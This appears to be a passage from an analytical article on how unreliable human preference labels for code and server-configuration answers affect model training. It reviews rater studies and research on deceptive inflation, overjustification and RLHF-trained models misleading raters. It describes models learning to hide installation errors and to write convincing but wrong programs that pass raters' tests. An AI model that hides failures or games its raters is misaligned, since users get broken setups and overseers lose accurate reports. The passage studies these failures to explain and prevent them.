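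Paying raters for agreement works badly when one rater knows something the others don't. Suppose nine in ten raters read the two SSH answers and choose the first. One rater runs both on an affected server and discovers that only the second works. If each match pays $2, reporting the truth earns 20 cents on average, and reporting the popular choice earns $1.80. The rater who spent 22 extra minutes finding the right answer would earn $1.60 less, on average, by reporting it.

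Honest labeling can still be stable, meaning that no rater would gain by changing strategy alone, if each rater expects the others to have found the same evidence and to report it. But *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that raters can also coordinate on a single report and all collect the maximum payment. With procedural answers, they don't need to communicate to do this, because everyone can see which answer looks better.

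Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse this problem through the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can make the effort to judge an essay's quality or just glance at its length and formatting. In their model, the glance takes no effort and gives every student the same impression, which is unrelated to quality. They prove that no broadly applicable scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest effort is the most rewarding outcome for everyone, because such a scheme can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about formatting.

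Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted person grade a random share of the essays that students have graded. A student who graded one of the selected essays earns money for matching the trusted grade, and a student whose graded essay was not selected receives a fixed payment. Other students' grades never affect the payment, so students have no reason to imitate them. Gao and colleagues show that this method needs fewer trusted grades than a wide range of schemes that combine trusted checks with payment for agreement between students. For configuration answers, the trusted grade would be the result of running the instructions.

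Xu and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that paying raters for agreement makes things worse. They argue that this conclusion depends on fixed payments for each task and on raters' quick impressions matching perfectly. In simulations where raters already work fairly hard, ranking them by agreement score and paying them by rank can motivate effort about as well as a substantial number of spot checks. When all raters make little effort, the scores become noisy and motivate them less. Xu and colleagues also accept that shared impressions are a real danger in labelling model answers, because judging whether an answer sounds authoritative is much easier than judging whether it is true.

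A more recent scheme, from Zhang, Pang and colleagues' *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), is designed to subtract the shared impression when raters copy their labels from a language model. The buyer first collects a model's labels. The scheme then groups questions by model label and rewards two raters for agreeing more often on the same question than across different questions in the same group. Someone who only copies the model should score close to zero.

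In simulations based on two sets of subjective labels, the scheme was the most robust one tested for identifying raters who copied or answered at random on some questions. The researchers warn that detecting more elaborate cheating may require many checks against known answers.

A buyer could adapt the scheme by using the label an LLM judge gives without running anything as a proxy for how the answers look. This adjustment would remove only the impressions that the judge shares with human readers. The scheme also needs pairs of raters who have both run the same comparison. If each rater independently runs one comparison in ten, both raters in a pair will have run a given comparison only 1% of the time, so most of the remaining agreement that the scheme rewards will still come from reading the answers.

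## What studies of raters have found

The accuracy of raters' labels depends partly on how often they run the answers, but no study appears to have measured how often they do so for commands, installations or settings. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judged short programs, bug fixes, one-line shell commands and replies to programming questions. Many of these people could have run the code, but the researchers mostly recorded their verdicts and not how they reached them.

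### Short programs

Liu and colleagues timed developers at 7.8 minutes per comparison while collecting human results for a benchmark called CodePrefBench. It includes 1,219 pairs of Python programs in which one program is known to be better. In 660 pairs one program had failed tests, in 352 one was slower, and in 207 one had a security weakness that an automatic scanner had flagged.

Eighteen developers took part, almost all with more than two years of programming experience, and the results use the majority view of three developers for each pair. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at about $6.10 a pair, but they value the developers' time at California's minimum wage, so a buyer who needs experienced programmers would pay more.

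The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on speed and 59.7% on security. They could also call a pair a tie, which earned half a point. The published margins reveal how many ties there were, so each score can be split into its parts:

| What differed | Right | Tie | Wrong | Score | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Speed | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
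| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

The security score is low mainly because the developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. They seldom picked the vulnerable program, but they usually didn't notice the vulnerability. They also didn't realise how much they missed. None of them reported low confidence in any category, and they were "very highly" confident more often about security (19.2%) than about speed (11.3%).

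The developers missed evidence that was in the code. Seven of the ready-made language models in the same comparison scored 94% or more on security from the code alone. Running the programs might not have helped the developers, because a vulnerable program usually produces the right output. Some configuration mistakes also cause no visible problem. For example, a user who follows the SSH answer that leaves password login on can still log in with a key.

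Correctness was easier to test. The developers noted that they could check it by hand, and most of the programs were short functions that anyone with Python can run on a few sample inputs. These comparisons took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with about 9 minutes for speed and security. Even so, the developers failed to pick the correct program in almost a quarter of the pairs, usually because they called a tie. A rater comparing two server set-ups has no test this easy, so 84.9% is probably too optimistic for configuration answers.

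The pairs were also unusually clear-cut, because Liu and colleagues had excluded any in which the two programs were about equally good. In a separate exercise, they paired two model-written answers to each of 309 harder programming tasks and asked three developers which answer they would use. Only 145 pairs, fewer than half, ended with a preference that none of the three contradicted. Buyers of preference labels mostly have pairs like these, with no known better answer.

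### Bug fixes with a reference answer

Raters can learn more from reading if they have a correct answer to compare with. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches (small code changes) that eight automatic repair tools had written to fix bugs in real projects. The developers saw each patch beside the fix made by the project's own programmers, along with the source code and the output of the failing tests. They were asked whether the two changes did the same thing, and could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

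Five developers judged each patch. All five gave the same answer for 118 patches (62.4%), and a majority agreed on 187. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.691, which researchers usually call substantial agreement (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

Agreement doesn't prove that the developers were right, but some independent evidence supports them. Le and colleagues also used two automatic test generators, whose tests showed that 51 of the patches were wrong. The developers' majority had rejected all 51. The tests found no errors in the other 101 patches that the majority rejected, so they confirm only about a third of the rejections.

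Some of the disagreement came from slips. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had differed from the majority to look at the patch again, without telling them the majority's view. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority's. Of the three who didn't, one was unsure about a complicated expression in the code. A second look takes little effort and can catch a misread command, but it gives the rater no new evidence about what happens when the command runs.

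Raters of installation advice rarely have a working procedure to compare it with. A buyer could supply one, but there are often several correct ways to change a setting. A rater who used the longer SSH answer as the reference might mark the shorter one wrong for leaving out a step that many servers don't need.

### Shell commands

Only one of these studies had people judge shell commands. In *NL2Bash*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) built the collection of requests and commands described earlier, then trained models to translate English requests into commands. They hired three freelancers who knew shell scripting to judge the models' commands, and a majority vote decided whether each one was correct.

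The freelancers mostly agreed. Agreement between any two of them was 0.83 to 0.90 on whether the whole command was right, and 0.81 to 0.89 on whether its structure was right, ignoring details such as file names. Lin and colleagues don't report whether the freelancers ran any commands. They suggest running two commands in a virtual environment and comparing the results, but leave that to future work.

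Their agreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared mistake. If they only read the commands, all three could accept one like the earlier `find` command, whose flaw depends on how the system records access times.

In preparing the collection, Lin and colleagues also removed some of what makes real commands hard to judge. They kept only single-line commands, left out any that set variables or redirected output to a file, and deleted `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, from the start of each line. Configuration commands commonly fail because the user lacks permission to run them, but judges of the prepared commands have little reason to check for this.

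The best model got 31% of commands fully right on a sample of 100 requests used during development and 36% on the final test. Lin and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because different groups of programmers judged them.

### Answers that read well

The study most like a preference comparison is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), in which Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They found errors in 52% of its answers overall and in 53% of its answers to how-to questions, the type closest to a request for set-up instructions. Those rates are out of date, because the free version of ChatGPT then used GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced, but how people dealt with the errors is still informative.

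Twelve people, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Each person had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, spending about four minutes on each pair of answers. They could search the web, read documentation and run code wherever they liked, but they couldn't search Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

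The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those answers contained errors. They failed to recognise incorrect answers as incorrect 39.34% of the time. If every question came up equally often, they chose ChatGPT's answer in about 43% of the pairs where it was wrong and were right in the other 57% or so. That is close to the invented figure of 0.55 used in the previous section.

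This estimate is rough because the study produced only 56 comparisons. Kabir and colleagues also counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any error, even a misused term, so some of the "incorrect" answers may have solved the user's problem.

All twelve participants tested part of at least one answer on their own computer, and nine used an online sandbox. Ten also read through the answers looking for flaws in the reasoning, and seven looked up terms they didn't know. Kabir and colleagues don't report which answers each person tested, so readers can't compare accuracy with and without running the code. They noticed that participants often missed errors when finding them required running the code or reading long documentation. This fits the idea that raters check what is easy to check, but it is an observation about twelve people, without a measured rate.

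In interviews, seven participants said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's answers were logical, comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between a participant's familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, though with so few people they could easily have failed to detect a real one. Participants found ChatGPT's answers convincing even though they correctly identified them about 81% of the time.

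The eight questions concerned web pages and code in C++, PHP, JavaScript and Python, most of which people can try in a browser or an online sandbox. Answers about mail servers or company sign-in rules would have been harder to test. The errors were also ones GPT-3.5 happened to make. In an experiment covered in the next section, raters missed more of a model's errors after researchers had trained it to win human approval.

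### When both answers work

A rater who can't tell which answer works may still have a strong opinion about how the answers are written. To study such opinions separately from correctness, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one respect: the number of comments, the division into functions, readability, or complexity (how quickly the time and memory a program needs grow with its input).

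The researchers hired 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. Three of them rated each pair of programs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). On average, two people's ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points. The difference was largest for comments, at 1.93 points, and smallest for readability, at 1.49.

For comparison, two people who picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. The experts may still have rated carefully, since two people with firm but opposite tastes also give very different ratings. But a buyer who knew one expert's view on comments could infer almost nothing about the next expert's.

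People who read configuration answers probably differ in similar ways. One administrator might want an explanation before every command, while another just wants to copy three lines. If neither runs the answers, these tastes can decide the label. Opposite tastes mostly add noise, but a taste that most raters share biases the labels. The participants in the ChatGPT study showed both patterns. Seven of the twelve said that clear and comprehensive explanations had won them over, but four liked ChatGPT's polite, structured style and two preferred the casual human one.

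Mokhova and colleagues left out a middle option because people tend to default to it. That makes sense for questions of taste, where the researchers wanted to know which way people lean. In CodePrefBench, the same choice would have hidden the most useful result. Developers unable to call a tie would have had to choose between programs that looked equally secure to them, and the data would not have shown that those labels were guesses.

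### Comparisons that raters skip

Some researchers let raters skip comparisons they can't judge. This keeps guesses out of the data, but it can also make the remaining labels look more representative than they are.

In *RouterWorld*, Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) asked six PhD-level experts to mark 150 model answers as correct or incorrect, each against a known correct answer, to check whether an LLM judge could be trusted to do the same. The experts were to skip any case they couldn't judge confidently, and the written guidelines give long programming tasks that need execution as an example.

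The experts agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and the LLM judge matched their majority verdict on 92% of the answers. We may learn little from these figures about answers that somebody has to run, because the experts were told to skip any they couldn't judge without running them. Li and colleagues also compared each expert separately with the judge, using between 86 and 100 of the 150 answers per expert, or 62% of all possible verdicts. They don't explain what happened to the rest, so skipping may account for all of the missing verdicts or only some of them.

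Leaving cases out can raise a study's figures considerably without any improvement in judgement, as two of the earlier studies show. Removing the ties from CodePrefBench raises the developers' accuracy on security from 59.7% to about 87%. Removing the "I don't know" answers from the patch study raises the share of patches with unanimous labels from 62.4% to 82.0%.

Skipping also affects what a reward model can learn. If raters skip most server set-ups but label most one-line commands, the reward model still has to score server set-ups during training, and it will rely mostly on what it learned from the easier answers.

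Raters who are forbidden to skip prompts may instead judge answers they only partly understand. GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's Gemini models, used to tell raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. In late 2024, Android Authority described new instructions, first reported by TechCrunch, to stop skipping such prompts and "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". A rater with no Linux experience may understand only the wording and layout of an installation guide.

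Google defended the change in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), saying that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms and that raters without specialist knowledge can still give useful feedback on matters such as formatting. That is reasonable if the record shows that the rater judged only the formatting. But a preference label doesn't include that information, so anyone who later trains on it would treat it as a judgement of the whole answer.

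The patch study suggests that it's better to let raters say they don't know. Le and colleagues gave developers that option and reported the number of "don't know" answers. They also found that developers spent longer on patches that they or others marked as unknown, which suggests that the option wasn't just a way to avoid work. For configuration answers, a buyer could add an option such as "I can't tell without running it" and send the comparisons marked that way to someone with a suitable machine.

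### Whether raters run the answers

None of these studies records whether the rater ran the answers in each comparison. The accuracy figures therefore mix labels based on reading with labels based on running the answers, in unknown proportions. The developers' 84.9% on correctness could come from people who tested nearly everything and still made mistakes, or from people who read well and tested only the hard cases. These explanations would have very different implications for server set-ups, which take much more effort to test.

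For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, three full-time professionals reviewed an automatic judge's verdicts on 946 pieces of work, including tasks in which the agent had to set up an environment. The reviewers had the issue description, a reference solution, the agent's changes and logs from running the code. A second researcher rechecked 48 of their decisions and found only one that needed correcting.

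People can apparently judge this kind of work consistently when they can see what happened, though the recheck measures agreement between two reviewers who saw the same evidence. The work was still slow, with the professionals averaging about one task an hour even though they didn't have to run anything themselves. Most of these tasks were larger than a typical question in a chat window, but the pace suggests that a rater can still have a lot of log reading to do after a machine has run the answer.

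Researchers can study what raters do by recording their eye movements and editor actions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* with 28 people who checked and repaired code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They told half of the participants where the code had come from, and that half searched for more information and repaired the code better but reported a heavier mental workload.

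That result may apply to paid raters, who usually know that a model wrote the answers, but the setting otherwise differed from theirs. The participants were university students and others from the local community. They worked in projects that the researchers had already set up, and they had to fix the errors as well as find them. A rater choosing between two installation guides has no prepared project and nothing to repair, and so has less reason to run anything.

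A similar recording on a labelling platform would show how often raters open a terminal, look up a package name or follow an answer to the end, and for which kinds of answer. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) took a step towards measuring what running adds by collecting votes on code that people could see running. A researcher could measure this for configuration answers by giving the same answers to two randomly chosen groups, one with only the text and one with a prepared machine, and comparing both groups' labels with the results of tests on the intended system. The results would replace the invented values of 0.55 for reading and 0.95 for running with measured ones.

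## What a model learns from labels given without running the answer

Until such measurements exist, the invented accuracies used earlier can still illustrate how preference labels affect training. Training can recover a preference for working answers if raters are right slightly more than half the time, but it teaches the model to give broken ones if their accuracy falls slightly below half.

### From label accuracy to reward

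Suppose that every comparison pairs a working answer with a broken one, that raters choose the working one with probability a, and that the gap between the two scores is the same for every pair. The Bradley-Terry formula then requires a = 1/(1 + exp(-d)), where d is the working answer's lead. Solving for d gives

d = ln(a/(1 - a))

If raters are right 95% of the time, the reward model scores the working answer 2.94 higher than the broken one. In the earlier examples, raters who run one comparison in ten were right 59% or 45.5% of the time. At 59%, the working answer's lead shrinks to 0.36, and at 45.5%, the broken answer scores 0.18 higher.

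The effect of a small lead depends on the penalty that keeps the main model close to where it started. With the usual penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the working answer by exp(d/β), where d is the lead and β is the penalty's weight. The table shows how often a model that started by giving each answer half the time would give the working answer after training.

| Label accuracy | Lead of the working answer | Working answers, strong penalty (β = 1) | Working answers, weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
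|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.59 | 0.36 | 59% | 97% |
| 0.455 | -0.18 | 45.5% | 14% |

With the strong penalty, the model is right exactly as often as the raters. With the weak penalty, it can be right 97% of the time even when 41% of the labels are wrong, because most labels still favor the correct answer. But when 54.5% of the labels are wrong, the weak penalty produces a model that is wrong 86% of the time.

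The gap varies across real pairs. In the earlier collection that mixed easy and misleading comparisons, raters who run one in ten are right 90.5% of the time on the easy half and 27.5% on the misleading half. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of pair apart will score working answers 2.25 higher than broken ones on the easy half and 0.97 lower on the misleading half. Training against this reward model then improves answers on the easy half and makes them worse on the misleading half. The average accuracy of 59% doesn't show this difference.

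### Rewarding how an outcome looks

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses where such errors come from when raters see only part of what happened. Its examples are software installations in which a model types commands into a terminal and the rater reads a log of the output. The state is everything true of the machine, including whether the software works, and the observation is what appears in the log. Different states can produce the same log.

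Training then goes wrong in the following steps:

1. Each sequence of states has a true value, G, which is the total reward that a fully informed rater would give it.
2. The rater sees only the observations and forms a belief, B, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that might have produced them.
3. The rater values each log at the average of G under that belief, and chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula.
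4. The developer fits a reward model as if the rater had seen the states. With enough labels, the reward model learns G_obs, the value that the rater's belief assigns to the log.
5. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of G_obs, so it rewards how good the outcome looks. The developer wanted it to maximise the average of G.

Real raters don't know exactly how the model behaves. A rater who did, and who reasoned perfectly about the consequences, could work out how often the model's installations fail without reading any logs, and so would still reward the right behaviour.

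Lang and colleagues describe the resulting failures by measuring how far a rater misjudges each outcome. The overestimation error is G_obs - G and the underestimation error is G - G_obs, with negative values set to zero. They average each error over everything the model does, and compare the trained behaviour with a reference, usually the best possible behaviour.

- Deceptive inflation means that the trained behaviour has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the rater.
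- Overjustification means that the trained behaviour has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is truly worse.

Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but informing the rater can take more effort than the information is worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

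Their Theorem 4.5 gives conditions under which at least one of these failures must occur. It assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation. If one behaviour is truly best but doesn't maximise the average of G_obs, and another maximises that average but isn't truly best, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the first.

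The proof uses the fact that a behaviour's average apparent value equals its average true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The trained behaviour looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worse, so it must have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both. Having more overestimation error while looking better is called deceptive inflation, and having less underestimation error while being worse is called overjustification.

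The theorem concerns the end point of training with unlimited labels. It doesn't show how often raters' beliefs are wrong enough to separate the two behaviours, or how far a real training run would go towards the bad one.

### Hidden errors and unnecessary logs

In the first installation example, the model has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics cards. After installing the drivers, the model can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages. This addition doesn't change the log of a successful installation, but it makes the log of a failed one identical to the log from stopping after the drivers.

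The drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r points because the rater dislikes it. The totals are therefore 1 for stopping, 11 for success, -4 for a visible failure and -4 - r for a hidden one. If h is the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a log that doesn't mention CUDA, that log looks worth

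h(-4 - r) + (1 - h) × 1 = 1 - h(5 + r)

Let r be 1, h be 0.5 and the chance of a successful installation be 50%. The silent log then looks worth -2 to the labeler. A normal installation is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (-4) = 3.5 on average, and it looks worth the same because its log shows any failure. Discarding the errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (-5) = 3 on average, but it looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (-2) = 4.5. Standard training therefore teaches the model to discard errors, which is deceptive inflation.

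Discarding errors looks better than a normal installation whenever a silent log looks better than a visible failure. This happens when h, the rater's probability that a silent log hides a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, training favours normal logging only when h is above about 83%.

More suspicion can also cause harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and h is 0.9. Stopping is now the best choice and is worth 1, but the resulting silent log looks worth -4.4. A normal installation is worth -2.5 on average and looks worth the same, while one that discards the errors looks worth about -2.9. Training now teaches the model overjustification, in this case attempting an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than a silent log.

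The second example involves installing Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy's installation normally logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as stopping after installing Python. The model can instead add `--verbose`, which produces a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues' formulas imply that a success without the long log is worth 5 more than stopping after Python, a failure is worth 1 less, and a success with the long log is worth 4 more if reading the log subtracts 1.

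Let t be the rater's probability that a silent log means NumPy is installed, so that a silent log looks worth 5t. If the installation succeeds half the time, the average values are:

| What the model does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value if t = 0.9 | Apparent value if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy normally | 2 | 1.75 | -0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
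| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A trusting rater therefore rewards a model that never installs NumPy, while a suspicious rater rewards one that produces unnecessary logs. The preference switches at t = 0.3. The normal installation doesn't look best at any value of t, because it sometimes leaves an error message, whereas stopping without installing NumPy always leaves the silent log.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

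A developer who knew the rater's belief about what happened could look for rewards that explain each label when averaged over that belief, instead of treating the label as a comparison of what really happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose belief they had specified, and compared the result with standard training.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Best behaviour | Standard training | Training that models the belief |
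|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install normally | Discard errors | Discard errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Stop | Install normally | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Install normally | Stop | Install normally |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install normally | Install with the long log | Install normally |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and modelling the belief fixed three of them. The cases were chosen to illustrate failure, so the proportions don't measure how common it is. The tasks were also small, with about seven possible states, and no humans provided labels.

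Modelling the belief didn't repair the first CUDA case because some rewards can't be recovered from the labels. Theorem 5.2 shows that even with unlimited labels and a perfectly known belief, a developer can determine G only up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. This is every change to G that comes from changing the rewards of individual states and averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible log.

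The CUDA example is ambiguous in this way because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the model discarded errors. If the rater thinks both explanations are equally likely, rewards of 10 for each kind of success would produce the same labels as rewards of 0 for a normal success and 20 for one with errors discarded. A developer who inferred the second set of rewards would train the model to discard errors. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

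The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Logs with only one explanation determine the value of stopping after Python, and the rater's value for a silent log then determines the value of a quiet success. Without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values.

The belief would be hard to obtain from real raters because it differs between people, and nobody holds a probability for every possible state of a server. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them, or combining many quick judgements based on partial information with a few slower ones based on full information. For configuration answers, the slower judgements would come from running the instructions.

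### When there is no log

A chatbot that explains how to turn off password login produces only text, a case that Lang and colleagues leave out of their analysis. They assume that observations depend on the environment's state and not directly on the model's actions, and they mention a system that reports on its own results as an additional problem.

Their framework can still describe a chat answer if the written text counts as part of the state. The rater sees the text but not what happens on the user's machine, so the same instructions look identical to the rater whether they succeed or fail.

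Suppose half of users' servers have the file that overrides the main SSH configuration, so the shorter of the two SSH answers works for half of users and the longer one works for all of them. A working answer is worth 1 and a failed one 0. A rater who doesn't know about the file might think the shorter answer is 90% likely to work and the longer one, with its odd extra step, 80% likely.

| Answer | True value | Apparent value | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
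|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Longer | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Training favours the shorter answer, which shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification compared with the longer one. There is no error message for the shorter answer to hide.

Greater suspicion of silent logs can change which CUDA behaviour looks best to a rater, but general suspicion doesn't change the SSH label. If a rater becomes 30 percentage points less confident in both SSH answers, the shorter one still leads by 10 points. The label would change only if the rater knew about the overriding file specifically or tested the answers on an affected server.

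The model also has more control over what the rater sees in a chat than it had in the CUDA example, where it could suppress errors but couldn't fake a success message. In a chat, it writes everything the rater reads, including any assurance that the steps work on all recent versions of Ubuntu. If such assurances raise the rater's confidence, training will reward them whether or not they are true.

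### An experiment with human raters

Lang and colleagues modeled their raters mathematically. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model makes real people worse at spotting its mistakes. They used two tasks with known answers. For reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. For programming, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

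The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes, during which they could write tests and run the code. They earned up to $9 for each correct judgement. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on the comparison site Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests available for each problem.

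Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. The table also shows how often raters accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
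|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming results are closest to judging configuration answers, because raters could run the code and still got worse at judging it. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the rater's tests, though it passed just 26.8% of the full test collection, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

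The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters had to rely more on their tests. Raters put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the weak reward caused much of the problem. A reward based on a quick configuration check could cause a similar problem. For example, both SSH answers pass `sshd -t`, so raters who ran only that check would give the model no extra reward for dealing with the overriding file.

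### The dispute over the set-up

Wen and colleagues attribute their results to ordinary training. Researchers who wanted to build on the experiment later inspected its code and concluded that much of the effect might come from an unrealistic experimental setup.

The critics found that the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut each one to 482 before showing it to the reading model. For most questions, the model no longer had the information it needed to find the right answer. It could still earn more reward by arguing persuasively, and the reward models scored its arguments without seeing the story. When the critics repeated the training with general preferences, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

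The critics then repeated this version, but gave both models the full story, used a newer main model that could read longer texts, and changed the prompt to ask for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was considerably lower, but it didn't fall during training as it had originally. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, but not all of it. They didn't have the budget to separate the other causes, and they didn't repeat the part of the study with human raters.

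Their objection to the programming experiment is weaker. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the code's length limit, so the model received truncated versions. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this and related problems explained most of the programming effect, and they didn't rerun that experiment. They also accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

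The original researchers replied that common training software also cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model trained on similar judgements, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable, but stood by their claim.

The critics have the better case about ordinary reading comprehension, where a developer can supply the story. But information is normally missing for configuration answers, because the model usually has no access to the user's server, and neither does the rater or the reward model. The disputed reading experiment may therefore resemble installation advice more closely than the task it was designed to study. It is still indirect evidence from small models that are now old, and the programming result comes from ten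 students.

### Using comparisons to correct the training data

Developers who can only get unreliable comparisons might still be able to use them differently. Before learning from preferences, a model usually learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) compared training the model on preferences with using the same kind of feedback to correct the demonstrations.

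The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for preference training, which adjusts the main model from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues' argument applies to DPO too, since it also learns from how answers look to the rater. In most of the experiments, small language models stood in for unreliable humans, writing flawed demonstrations for larger models and making flawed comparisons of the larger models' answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

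DPO brought little or no improvement when both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, though it did help on the mathematics task when the comparisons were always right. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model learn the errors in the comparisons, while a strong one kept it from changing enough to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations.

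Their alternative, iterative label refinement, repeats the following steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat the errors it learned.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations where the rater prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% in each round.
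5. Train a new model from scratch on the corrected collection.

This method improved the models more than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size that Ye and colleagues tested. The comparisons were unreliable but still necessary, because replacing demonstrations without asking a rater made the models worse.

A smaller study with people gave a similar result. Paid workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Over two rounds, the model trained on corrected demonstrations improved more than the models trained with DPO. One worker had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another replaced this with a model's correct explanation.

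The method still needs comparisons that are right more than half the time. Suppose that in 100 cases only the new answer works, and in another 100 only the existing demonstration does. A developer who follows every label from raters with an accuracy of 0.59 will fix 59 demonstrations and break 41, a net gain of 18. At an accuracy of 0.455, the developer will break about nine more than they fix. A collection of installation guides could therefore get worse with each round if raters kept preferring neat but broken answers.

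Ye and colleagues didn't test training with a separate reward model, and they note that time limits may not produce the same mistakes as a task that is truly too hard for the rater. A rater with unlimited time but no server is a third case. The study's database task is the closest to judging configuration instructions, because the simulated raters compared queries without running them, while Ye and colleagues scored the final models by running the queries.

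Correcting demonstrations makes it easier to decide what to run. With 1,000 demonstrations and a limit of 15%, a developer would have at most 150 replacements to test in each round. If each test took 25 minutes, as in the earlier invented example, testing all 150 would take about 63 hours. The developer could then reject any replacement that failed before the next model learned from it.

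## Giving raters the means to run the answer

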